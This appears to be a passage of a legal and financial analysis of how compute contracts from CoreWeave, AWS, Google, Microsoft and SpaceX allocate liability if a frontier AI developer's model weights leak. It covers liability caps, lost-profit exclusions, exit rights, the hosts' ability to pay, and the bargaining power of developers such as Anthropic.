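In *Silverpop*, the case was decided by the court's holding that the lost value of a leaked mailing list was a consequential loss. The first item settles that question in the customer's favour, so a developer with OpenAI's terms wouldn't have to argue that safekeeping was a main purpose of the contract.

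This item helps the developer even though the exclusion doesn't apply to a breach of confidentiality. The foreseeability rule in *Hadley* still applies, and CoreWeave might argue that neither side foresaw a $20 billion loss from one file. Calling the loss direct makes that argument harder. The developer must still prove the amount with reasonable certainty under New York law.

The item also helps to show that weights are confidential information under this contract. Section 6(a) covers information that one party discloses to the other or the other obtains by inspection or observation, and it doesn't mention customer data by name. CoreWeave could claim that files on a machine only OpenAI controls were never disclosed to it. But the item provides for leaks of customer data caused by a breach of section 6, which would make little sense if such leaks couldn't breach that section.

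In version B, CoreWeave could use the same wording against the developer. The parties agreed that damages from a leak are direct when a breach of section 6 caused them, which might imply that damages from other leaks are not. The developer would answer that the list adds to the ordinary meaning of direct damages without narrowing it. The developer is probably right, but if it had lost on section 6, it would still have to overcome *Silverpop*'s reasoning.

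The remaining items don't depend on section 6, so they also apply to a breach of the security standards. Like the usual super-cap lists, they cover little of what a developer loses when its weights leak. Investigation and repair costs qualify automatically only to the extent that the law requires the work, so CoreWeave could dispute much of the $30 million. A fine from the European Commission under the AI Act probably wouldn't qualify, because the Commission isn't a "state or federal" agency in the ordinary American sense.

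Section 8(b) lifts the exclusion for breaches of the data processing agreement, which protects personal data, but the security cap still applies. If thieves took users' conversations along with the weights, the developer could claim revenue lost when users left over the privacy breach. It would struggle to claim revenue lost to a rival running its model, because the breach of the data processing agreement didn't cause that loss.

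### What Meta's contract adds and takes away

Meta's contract looks stronger at first. Section 7(a) expressly includes processed customer data in the customer's confidential information. Section 7(b) requires each party to protect confidential information from disclosure to or access by third parties, without specifying a standard of care. Under section 9(c), the cap doesn't apply to breaches of section 7.

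The end of section 9(c) reverses much of this by providing that a breach of section 4, on privacy and customer data, or section 5, on security, "shall not constitute a breach of Section 7". Section 9(a) sets a separate redacted cap for breaches of sections 4 and 5. Version B, the break-in, is a failure to maintain the safeguards in section 5, so that cap would almost certainly apply.

Version A is harder to classify. Section 4(d) prohibits CoreWeave from accessing or sharing customer data except to provide the service or comply with the law, and section 5(a) prohibits copying or disclosing it without the customer's authority. An employee's theft would violate both. CoreWeave would conclude that the theft doesn't breach section 7 and that the cap applies.

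Meta could reply that the sentence only prevents a breach of section 4 or 5 from automatically counting as a breach of section 7, so an act that breaches section 7 in its own right would remain uncapped. Meta could add that section 7 would otherwise have no reason to name customer data as confidential. CoreWeave would answer that the definition still matters for other purposes, such as who owns the data and what happens when a court orders its disclosure. CoreWeave's reading seems somewhat better. Section 7(b) is so broad that almost any leak would breach it, so Meta's reading would leave the sentence with almost no effect.

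Winning that argument might not bring Meta much more money, because section 9(b) excludes lost profits, revenue and goodwill, along with consequential damages. The unredacted part of section 9(c) lifts only the caps in section 9(a), like the carve-out that failed to help the customer in *Silverpop*. However, section 9(b) is "subject to" section 9(c), which also contains a redacted sentence. The cross-reference would be pointless if nothing in section 9(c) affected the exclusion, so the redacted sentence probably lifts it in some cases. Those cases might include breaches of confidentiality or be much narrower.

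Section 9(b) also excludes "cover", the extra cost of buying a replacement service, which could be large for a developer that leaves its host after a leak. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later that quarter, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). If other hosts' prices rose as much, a customer that had been paying $10 billion a year at the old prices would pay about $3.75 billion a year more for a replacement. OpenAI's contract doesn't list cover among the excluded losses, and courts ordinarily treat it as a direct loss.

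In section 4(f) of its contract, Meta accepts that CoreWeave will not "in any way be liable" for the data Meta stores with it. A court would probably read this as covering only the data's content, which is how OpenAI's contract words the same disclaimer. The rest of the section concerns Meta's responsibility for the lawfulness of what it stores, and a separate cap for breaches of sections 4 and 5 would be strange if CoreWeave could never be liable for customer data. A literal reading is still a further risk for Meta, because it would free CoreWeave from paying anything for stolen weights.

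Section 4(f) also frees CoreWeave from liability for data lost through the use of Meta's account or passwords, "whether authorized or not". A developer with these terms would bear the loss if a thief used a stolen password. Under OpenAI's contract, CoreWeave would still be liable in such a case if it had breached the security standards.

| Term | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a breach of confidentiality | None | None |
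| Exclusion of lost revenue after a breach of confidentiality | Lifted | Not lifted in the published text |
| Security failure that exposes customer data | Separate cap, unless it also breaches confidentiality | Separate cap, and declared not to breach confidentiality |
| Gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No cap or exclusion | No exception in the published text |
| Losses from a leak of customer data agreed to be direct | Yes, if section 6 was breached | None in the published text |
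| Indemnity for third-party claims over a security failure | Yes | No |

Under the published text, a developer with Meta's terms would probably recover its $30 million in both versions of the test case. To recover more, it would have to persuade a court that the weights' lost value was a direct loss and not a form of lost profit. If it succeeded, the security cap would limit its recovery, unless the theft also breached section 7, in which case recovery would be unlimited. Unlike OpenAI, Meta would have to rely on New York's general rules to escape the limits if there was gross negligence.

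Meta may have had less reason to press for better terms. In 2023 it was giving away the weights of its main models, the Llama family, so a stolen copy would have harmed it much less than it would harm OpenAI. Meta probably worried more about its users' personal data, which several of the contract's exhibits cover. Its contract is a poor guide to the terms available to developers that want to keep their weights secret.

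### What other CoreWeave customers got

Another customer's agreement, which CoreWeave filed before it listed its shares in March 2025, contains a broader security indemnity. CoreWeave must defend and indemnify that customer against third-party claims over any security incident, even if CoreWeave did nothing wrong, except to the extent that the customer or its users or representatives caused the incident. OpenAI's indemnity covers security incidents only to the extent that CoreWeave breached the security standards, although OpenAI is also protected against claims over CoreWeave's negligence or breach of contract.

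If criminals used the stolen model to defraud people and the victims sued the developer, this broader indemnity would cover the developer's defence and any settlement that CoreWeave approved, even if the intruder had used a flaw that nobody knew about. It wouldn't cover the developer's own lost profits.

The disclaimer for customer data varies too. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces the wording of a CoreWeave agreement, possibly the same one, and compares it with wording that matches Meta's. The customer is again "solely responsible" for its data, but this does not reduce CoreWeave's other obligations. CoreWeave is excused from liability only for data lost "solely" through the actions of the customer or people using its account. If CoreWeave's carelessness contributed to a loss through a stolen password, a customer with this wording could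 still bring a claim.

CoreWeave evidently negotiates these clauses customer by customer. The agreements are too few and too heavily redacted to show whether its terms have become more generous over time or whether some customers bargained harder.

### What an unlimited promise from CoreWeave is worth

A developer with OpenAI's terms might win a judgment for $20.03 billion and still not collect it. CoreWeave had $4.12 billion in cash and $87.46 billion in total liabilities at the end of September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). The judgment would be nearly five times that cash and almost two thirds of the company's market value, which was about $31.6 billion the day after it reported those results.

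CoreWeave's earnings couldn't easily fill the gap. CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and a net loss of $709 million, and it expected to pay at least $1.05 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. Its debt is near $47 billion, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. The Daily Upside reported that in October, the prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, implied a 60% chance that CoreWeave would default.

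Fortune (2026) reported $46.7 billion of property and equipment on CoreWeave's balance sheet in August, mostly AI chips, although some investors fear that the chips will lose value quickly. But lenders have first claim on much of this property. CoreWeave borrows through loans tied to individual customer contracts, and Toyo Keizai's *エヌビディアも出資するAIクラウドのコアウィーブが｢無担保社債に頼らない資金計画｣を提示* (2026) reports that these loans can cover 70% to 100% of the spending on the equipment involved. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, secured lenders would be paid first from the sale of the chips, and a customer that had won a lawsuit would share whatever remained with the other unsecured creditors.

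The customer's claim might also be against a company that does not own the machines holding its weights. Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts* (2025) lists loans to separate borrowing companies, such as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. II, and the parent backed these loans with a guarantee and a pledge. The lenders would be paid from the borrowing companies' assets before any money reached the parent. A customer whose contract is with the parent would therefore rank behind the lenders, even if its weights had leaked from machines that one of the borrowing companies owned.

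OpenAI's contract also lets either party assign the whole agreement to an affiliate without consent. Under Meta's contract, Meta cannot reasonably refuse an assignment to a CoreWeave affiliate if CoreWeave needs the assignment to finance an order and the affiliate passes Meta's checks on new suppliers. The original provider ordinarily remains liable after such a transfer unless the customer releases it. A developer should still insist that the parent guarantee its affiliates' liability for leaks, as it has given guarantees to its lenders.

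Insurance could cover part of the gap. Neither contract's published text requires CoreWeave to insure against a leak, although an exhibit or order form might. Even for very large companies, cyber insurance generally runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. That would cover the $30 million of cleanup costs but only a small part of a $20 billion loss. Insurers commonly exclude attacks by hostile states, which are among the most likely thieves of frontier weights.

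CoreWeave might still be able to pay a large judgment over time. At the end of September, its customers had committed to about $132.5 billion of future business, and Nvidia has agreed to buy its unused capacity through April 2032. CoreWeave could also offer computing instead of cash. Intrator told analysts that waiting buyers would take all the company's capacity, so a developer short of chips might accept several years of free service as part of a settlement. Lenders would probably object, because they rely on the cash CoreWeave earns from the same machines. The developer would also have reason to avoid bankrupting a company that runs its models.

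CoreWeave's limited ability to pay weakens its incentive to prevent leaks but doesn't remove it. Shareholders can't lose more than their stake in the company, so a possible loss of $100 billion gives them no more reason to spend on security than a loss just large enough to wipe them out. The risk of being wiped out is still a far stronger incentive than liability capped at $50 million. As a source of compensation, however, a hyperscaler's promise to pay up to $10 billion for every kind of loss might be worth more to a developer than CoreWeave's promise to pay without limit.

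The developer's best security could be the money it owes its host. If the developer in the test case had three years left on a take-or-pay commitment of $10 billion a year, it could recover the whole $20.03 billion by withholding fees, even if the host had no cash. But both CoreWeave contracts bar the customer from withholding or offsetting the amounts it owes "for any reason". CoreWeave's lenders probably insist on such clauses, since the customers' payments support their loans. The prohibition would matter even more in bankruptcy, because American law generally preserves existing rights of set-off but doesn't create new ones.

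A developer could ask for an exception that applies only after a court has ruled on its claim, and only to a fixed share of each payment. A limit of 20%, for example, would let the developer in the test case recover $2 billion a year, while the lenders could still count on the other 80%. The agreement would also have to cover affiliates, because the developer might owe its fees to one CoreWeave company while another owed it damages, and a court might not let it set one debt against the other.

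## Anthropic's compute contracts: how much bargaining power does a frontier developer have?

CoreWeave accepted uncapped liability to OpenAI for breaches of confidentiality, but CoreWeave might be unable to pay. Whether a hyperscaler would make the same promise depends on how much it needs the developer and how easily the developer could switch to another provider. Some of the best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude and rents computing from all three hyperscalers. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

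### Nearly $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic put its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion in its amended S-1 of 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Almost all of that is for computing power, equipment leases and data centres. About $314 billion of the total is purchase commitments, up from $55 billion at the end of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

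The table shows Anthropic's commitments to the hyperscalers and to SpaceX, which also rents out AI chips. The amounts for Google, AWS and SpaceX come from the November amendment. The Microsoft amount and the exit terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which lists the deals in the October filing. The yearly averages assume level spending, except SpaceX's, which is the full monthly rate times twelve.

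| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Google's uncured material breach |
| AWS | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $6.8 billion | Microsoft's uncured material breach, or capacity it doesn't deliver |
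| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The three hyperscaler contracts are take-or-pay. Anthropic wrote in a confidential draft of the filing that if its spending falls short, "we must pay Google the difference", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Mint reports that the AWS contract has a similar "true-up" payment.

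These accounts cover prices, contract periods and exit rights, but not liability caps or who would pay if Claude's weights leaked from a supplier's machines. Even if securities rules required Anthropic to publish one of these contracts, it could probably redact the caps, as CoreWeave did. The commercial terms are therefore the best guide here to each side's bargaining power over liability.

### What a cap of one year's fees would cover

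If the AWS contract capped liability at a year's fees and all fees counted, the cap would average $11 billion. That is 220 times the test case's cap, which is $50 million if only storage fees count. The next table applies a cap of one average year's fees to each supplier and assumes that, as in the test case, the developer loses $20 billion in profits and spends $30 million on cleanup.

| Supplier | Cap | Recovery if the contract excludes lost profits | Recovery if it doesn't |
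|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $16.5 billion | $30 million | $16.5 billion |
| AWS | $11 billion | $30 million | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $6.8 billion | $30 million | $6.8 billion |
| SpaceX | $37 billion | $30 million | $20.03 billion |

A developer with limited bargaining power should therefore negotiate the exclusion before the cap. Removing the exclusion from the AWS contract would gain the developer nearly $11 billion, even if the cap stayed the same.

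The actual cap would also be lower at first, because standard contracts base it on fees already paid, and Anthropic's payments grow as suppliers deliver capacity. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the newsletter thezvi. That figure and half-year figures from Tom's Hardware suggest it spent about $14 billion across all its suppliers in the year to June 2026. AWS's cap would have reached $11 billion by then only if AWS had received almost 80% of that spending.

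A developer loses the same amount whichever host leaks its weights, but how much it can recover depends on that host's contract. If Anthropic ran the same model at all four suppliers, its claim for a theft from Microsoft would have the lowest cap of the four. A developer that uses many hosts should therefore ask each for the same fixed sum for stolen weights, regardless of how much it pays that host.

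### Anthropic's strengths

Anthropic spends far more than the customers whose contracts are public. Snap got Google to lift both the liability cap and the consequential-damages exclusion for breaches of confidentiality by committing to spend $400 million a year. Anthropic has committed about 40 times as much per year to Google and 27 times as much to AWS. If deal size were all that mattered, Anthropic should have got terms at least as good as Snap's.

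Anthropic also has alternatives to the suppliers in the table. It has deals for Nvidia chips with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and one for AMD chips. It built software that distributes work across four kinds of chip so that it depends less on any single supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease computing capacity in data centres for which outside partners provide the buildings, power and operations. It can afford these alternatives, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

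Anthropic Direct wouldn't solve the problem of weight custody. The partner's technicians could still touch the machines, so the developer would need the same promises about insiders that OpenAI obtained from CoreWeave. The partner might also be much smaller than a hyperscaler, with less money to pay a judgment.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also profit from selling Claude. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The rate may have risen since. Sales through the three clouds were about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's fees to all its channel partners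 grew by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the whole increase went to the three clouds, they would be keeping about a third of those sales. A rival selling a stolen copy of Claude cheaply would reduce that income, so the clouds have a reason to guard the weights whatever the contract says.

Finally, Anthropic keeps buying more, which gives it new chances to negotiate. In the draft that Reuters described in late September, Anthropic had committed $111.1 billion to Google, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion to SpaceX. By early November all three commitments had grown, SpaceX's by $36 billion. A customer loses its main leverage when it signs a long contract, and Pinterest probably lost its leverage this way when it promised most of its business to AWS. But each time Anthropic adds to an order, it can ask to reopen the liability clause, and a supplier that refuses risks losing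 a large new sale.

### Its suppliers' strengths

The suppliers' main advantage is that there aren't enough AI chips. Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". In the third quarter of 2026 its customers wanted more than it could serve, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) describes Anthropic as struggling to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft. A supplier with other buyers waiting can refuse a liability clause it dislikes and sell the same chips to one of them.

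The hyperscalers Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic through their Gemini and Nova models, and they also decide how much computing capacity Anthropic gets from them. Anthropic warned in the draft that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if suppliers reduced, repriced or ended its access to computing.

The resale business that gives the clouds a reason to protect Claude also makes Anthropic dependent on them. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue through the three clouds in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They see its pricing and commercial terms, and they could favour their own models when selling to customers. If Anthropic sued AWS over a leak, it would be suing a supplier of its computing capacity, one of its main sales channels and one of its largest shareholders. Even without open retaliation, Anthropic would probably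 worry about its place in the queue for the next generation of chips.

About 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, so Anthropic can't gain bargaining power by threatening to withdraw that money.

The exit terms suggest how much bargaining power each side had. Google and AWS gave Anthropic only the right to leave after an uncured material breach. Nscale lets Anthropic leave if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, and it charges only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda accepted delivery milestones. The smaller companies seem to have conceded more because they needed the customer more, and CoreWeave's uncapped promise to OpenAI fits this pattern. If the pattern extends to liability, the hosts that offer developers the most generous clauses will be the ones least able to pay under them.

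### Leaving after a leak

A developer that can't recover its loss might still punish the host by leaving. Suppose the weights leak from AWS two years into the contract. If Anthropic spends its minimum commitment evenly over the term, $88 billion of it would remain. Losing that revenue would be a much larger penalty for AWS than paying damages capped at $11 billion, and an exclusion of lost profits would not reduce it.

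But Anthropic would have to show that the leak was a material breach that AWS hadn't cured. Courts generally call a breach material if it deprives the other side of much of what it bargained for. AWS could use the reasoning in *Silverpop* to argue that Anthropic bargained for computing and received it on time. Anthropic would answer that no lab would put its weights on machines that didn't keep them secret. Anthropic's argument seems better than AWS's if AWS employees stole the weights, but weaker if AWS missed a single software patch.

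The word "uncured" gives AWS another defence. It could claim to have cured the breach by fixing the flaw and dismissing the thief. Anthropic would reply that nobody can retrieve a copied file, so the breach cannot be cured. Contracts often leave this question open, and a short clause would settle it in the developer's favour.

If Anthropic stopped spending over a breach that an arbitrator later decided wasn't material, it could owe the whole shortfall. With $88 billion remaining and a 30% chance of losing that argument, the expected cost would be about $26 billion, more than the $20 billion the developer in the test case lost through the leak. A careful company would probably keep paying and sue for damages instead, but the cap and the exclusion would then apply.

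Anthropic would also struggle to move its work to another provider. It announced in April that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. The company describes moving to other providers as "costly, time-consuming" and potentially harmful to its efficiency. It would have to buy replacement capacity in the same market where it was already paying extra for short-term supply.

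Amazon also would not lose the full $88 billion, because it would get its chips back and, while chips are scarce, could rent many of them to somebody else, perhaps at a higher price. It would lose more where it built for Anthropic alone. Mint reports that Amazon dedicated its Rainier data centre campus to Anthropic's models, and a new tenant would have to adapt its software to Amazon's own chips. Anthropic's threat to leave is therefore weakest in a shortage and grows stronger if supply catches up. It also weakens as the contract runs out, since only $22 billion of the commitment would remain after eight years.

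The developer could ask for a milder right that it would actually use, such as a 10% cut in the price of all remaining service if the host's breach causes a leak. Two years into the AWS contract, that cut would be worth $8.8 billion. The developer would keep its chips and wouldn't have to prove lost profits, and the host would pay gradually out of revenue it was going to receive anyway.

### Amazon's stake in its customer

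Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so a leak would cost them money regardless of the contract terms. Bloomberg's calculations, reported in a Hindustan Times article on the cloud partnerships, put Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9%, plus notes that could convert into another 11%. An agreement limits Amazon's ownership to 12%, but Amazon can waive the limit. Google held at least 6.6%.

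Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at about $74 billion in April, based on a company valuation of $380 billion, and that the valuation had since reached $965 billion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Amazon's April holding was about a fifth of the company. A fifth of $1.75 trillion is $350 billion, so a fall of about 3% in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon as much as the average year's fees from the AWS contract.

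If a leak reduced Anthropic's value by the $20 billion of lost profits in the test case, Amazon would lose about $4 billion through its shares and notes. Under the standard AWS terms, it would owe the developer $30 million. Amazon's investment would then give it more than 130 times as strong a financial incentive to prevent a leak as the contract would.

However, none of that $4 billion would go to the developer. The people who set data centre security budgets also don't manage Amazon's investments, and Amazon could reduce its exposure by selling shares once it is free to do so. The size of the penalty is hard to predict, because investors might ignore the theft of a model that Anthropic was about to replace, or they might panic and cut Anthropic's value by far more than $20 billion.

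Competition can cancel out the incentive. If Claude's customers left after a leak, some would move to Gemini. In the test case, Google would lose about $1.3 billion through its 6.6% stake, but it would break even if its own AI business captured 6.6% of the $20 billion in profits that Anthropic lost. Google would still have reason to avoid a leak, which would badly damage its cloud business. But a supplier that is both a shareholder and a rival may gain less from protecting the weights than its shareholding suggests.

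Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes compensation cheaper for Amazon. If Amazon paid Anthropic $20 billion in damages, the value of its holding would rise by about a fifth of that, so its net cost would be about $16 billion. A developer could use this to argue for a higher cap from an investor than from any other host.

### Renting from SpaceX

SpaceX merged in February 2026 with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok models compete directly with Claude. SpaceX wrote in its S-1, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of two sites where it was also renting capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX therefore holds, or could hold, a rival's weights at the site where it trains its own model.

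Under the original agreement of May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX later amended its description of the agreement to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

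The two companies then expanded the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027.

At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. That should have given Anthropic a lot of bargaining power, yet the exit clause seems to be SpaceX's usual one. Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, pays $150 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice after three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Google agreed to pay $920 million a month on similar notice terms from the end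 of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that if computing became very tight, "we might need it back". The clause shows that SpaceX values being able to take the chips back more than being sure of keeping its largest customer. It may also suit Anthropic, which expects large amounts of its own capacity in 2027.

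For a developer whose weights leaked, this contract would be the easiest of the four to leave. The developer wouldn't have to prove a breach, let alone a material one. It could delete its weights from SpaceX's machines the same day, though it would still owe about $9.3 billion in fees for the notice period at the full rate. That is far less than the $88 billion that might be at stake with AWS.

SpaceX can also end the contract on 90 days' notice. If a developer sued it for $20 billion, SpaceX might give that notice, and the developer would have to leave long before a court decided anything. That would be a serious threat to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, and SpaceX's share at full rate is more than a third of that. A mutual exit right therefore discourages the customer from enforcing whatever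 liability clause it has. A clause barring the host from ending the contract while a claim over a leak is pending could fix this.

It is less clear what SpaceX would owe after a leak. On 29 May 2026, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement" and cited the rule on material contracts. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days later, includes one new exhibit under material contracts, which may be the Anthropic agreement. The SEC released its correspondence with SpaceX on 13 July (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026, *Post-mortem*).

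SpaceX's notes to its accounts summarise the agreement's fee, termination right and ownership terms but don't mention liability. The customer keeps "ownership and intellectual property rights in its content, AI models, and related data". This term wouldn't help Anthropic much if a hacker broke in, because it doesn't promise security. It would matter if SpaceX's own engineers studied Claude's weights to improve Grok. SpaceX could hardly claim a right to the weights, and Anthropic could sue for misuse of a trade secret, a claim that doesn't depend on the contract. In states with a rule like California's section 1668, a cap couldn't limit that claim if the misuse was wilful.

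Theft of weights by a rival that hosts them would be hard to prove. The rival could profit without publishing or selling them, and if it studied them to improve its own model, there would be little visible trace. A developer renting from a rival therefore needs access logs and outside inspections even more, and should also ask for a ban on the host's AI researchers entering the areas where the developer's machines run.

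### Why a hyperscaler would refuse unlimited liability

A hyperscaler can reasonably object to the size of the possible loss. If a leak cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the loss at its listing valuation would be $175 billion, more than AWS will receive under the ten-year minimum. A court wouldn't simply award the fall in the share price, because Anthropic would have to prove its own lost profits. But a supplier can't predict what a court would accept, and the most valuable customers would bring the largest claims.

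The developer can offer to pay the provider for taking on the risk. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, the premium for covering a $20 billion loss is $200 million. That is less than 2% of the AWS fees, and Anthropic could pay it as a surcharge. For a $175 billion loss, the premium rises to $1.75 billion, or about 16% of the fees, and the developer might prefer to spend that money on security. Since nobody knows either the probability or the loss, the two sides could reasonably disagree about the fair price by a factor of ten.

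Insurance wouldn't cover the gap, because cyber cover is much smaller than such losses and a shared flaw could cause several of them at once. If an unknown flaw in the software that separates AWS customers exposed five labs' weights in the same week, five claims of $20 billion would total $100 billion.

The hyperscaler would also worry about precedent, though this objection is weaker than it looks. A drug company with secret formulas or a bank with trading software could ask for whatever Anthropic got, and some large customers negotiate a right to terms as good as anyone else's. But Google's contract with Snap, which leaves liability for confidentiality breaches uncapped, has been public since 2017, and Google's online terms still don't include that exception. A host could also limit the promise to customers that spend more than, say, $5 billion a year, and very few companies would qualify.

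The hosts have a better reason to refuse unlimited liability, and it applies particularly to frontier developers. Anthropic's models run at several suppliers and on its own leased machines. If a copy of Claude appeared on the internet, each host would blame the others or Anthropic's own staff. Having many suppliers helps Anthropic bargain, but it would make this claim harder to prove. A hyperscaler with unlimited liability and plenty of cash would be the obvious company to sue, even if the leak had happened at a smaller host that could pay nothing.

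The developer could partly address this concern by giving each host a slightly different copy of the weights. Tiny changes to the weights need not affect how well the model works, and they could show which host's copy was stolen, unless the thief altered the file enough to hide them. Each host would then be liable only for a leak of its own copy.

Given these objections, a hyperscaler would probably accept unlimited liability for its own deliberate misuse of the weights, since refusing would suggest that it expected to misuse them. A developer of Anthropic's size also has a fair chance of getting the terms Snap got for theft by the host's employees. Unlimited liability for break-ins seems much less likely while chips are scarce. The developer could instead propose that the host cover losses from break-ins, including lost profits, up to three years' average fees. At AWS, that cap would be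 $33 billion, which would pay for the whole loss in the test case and still give Amazon a known maximum liability.
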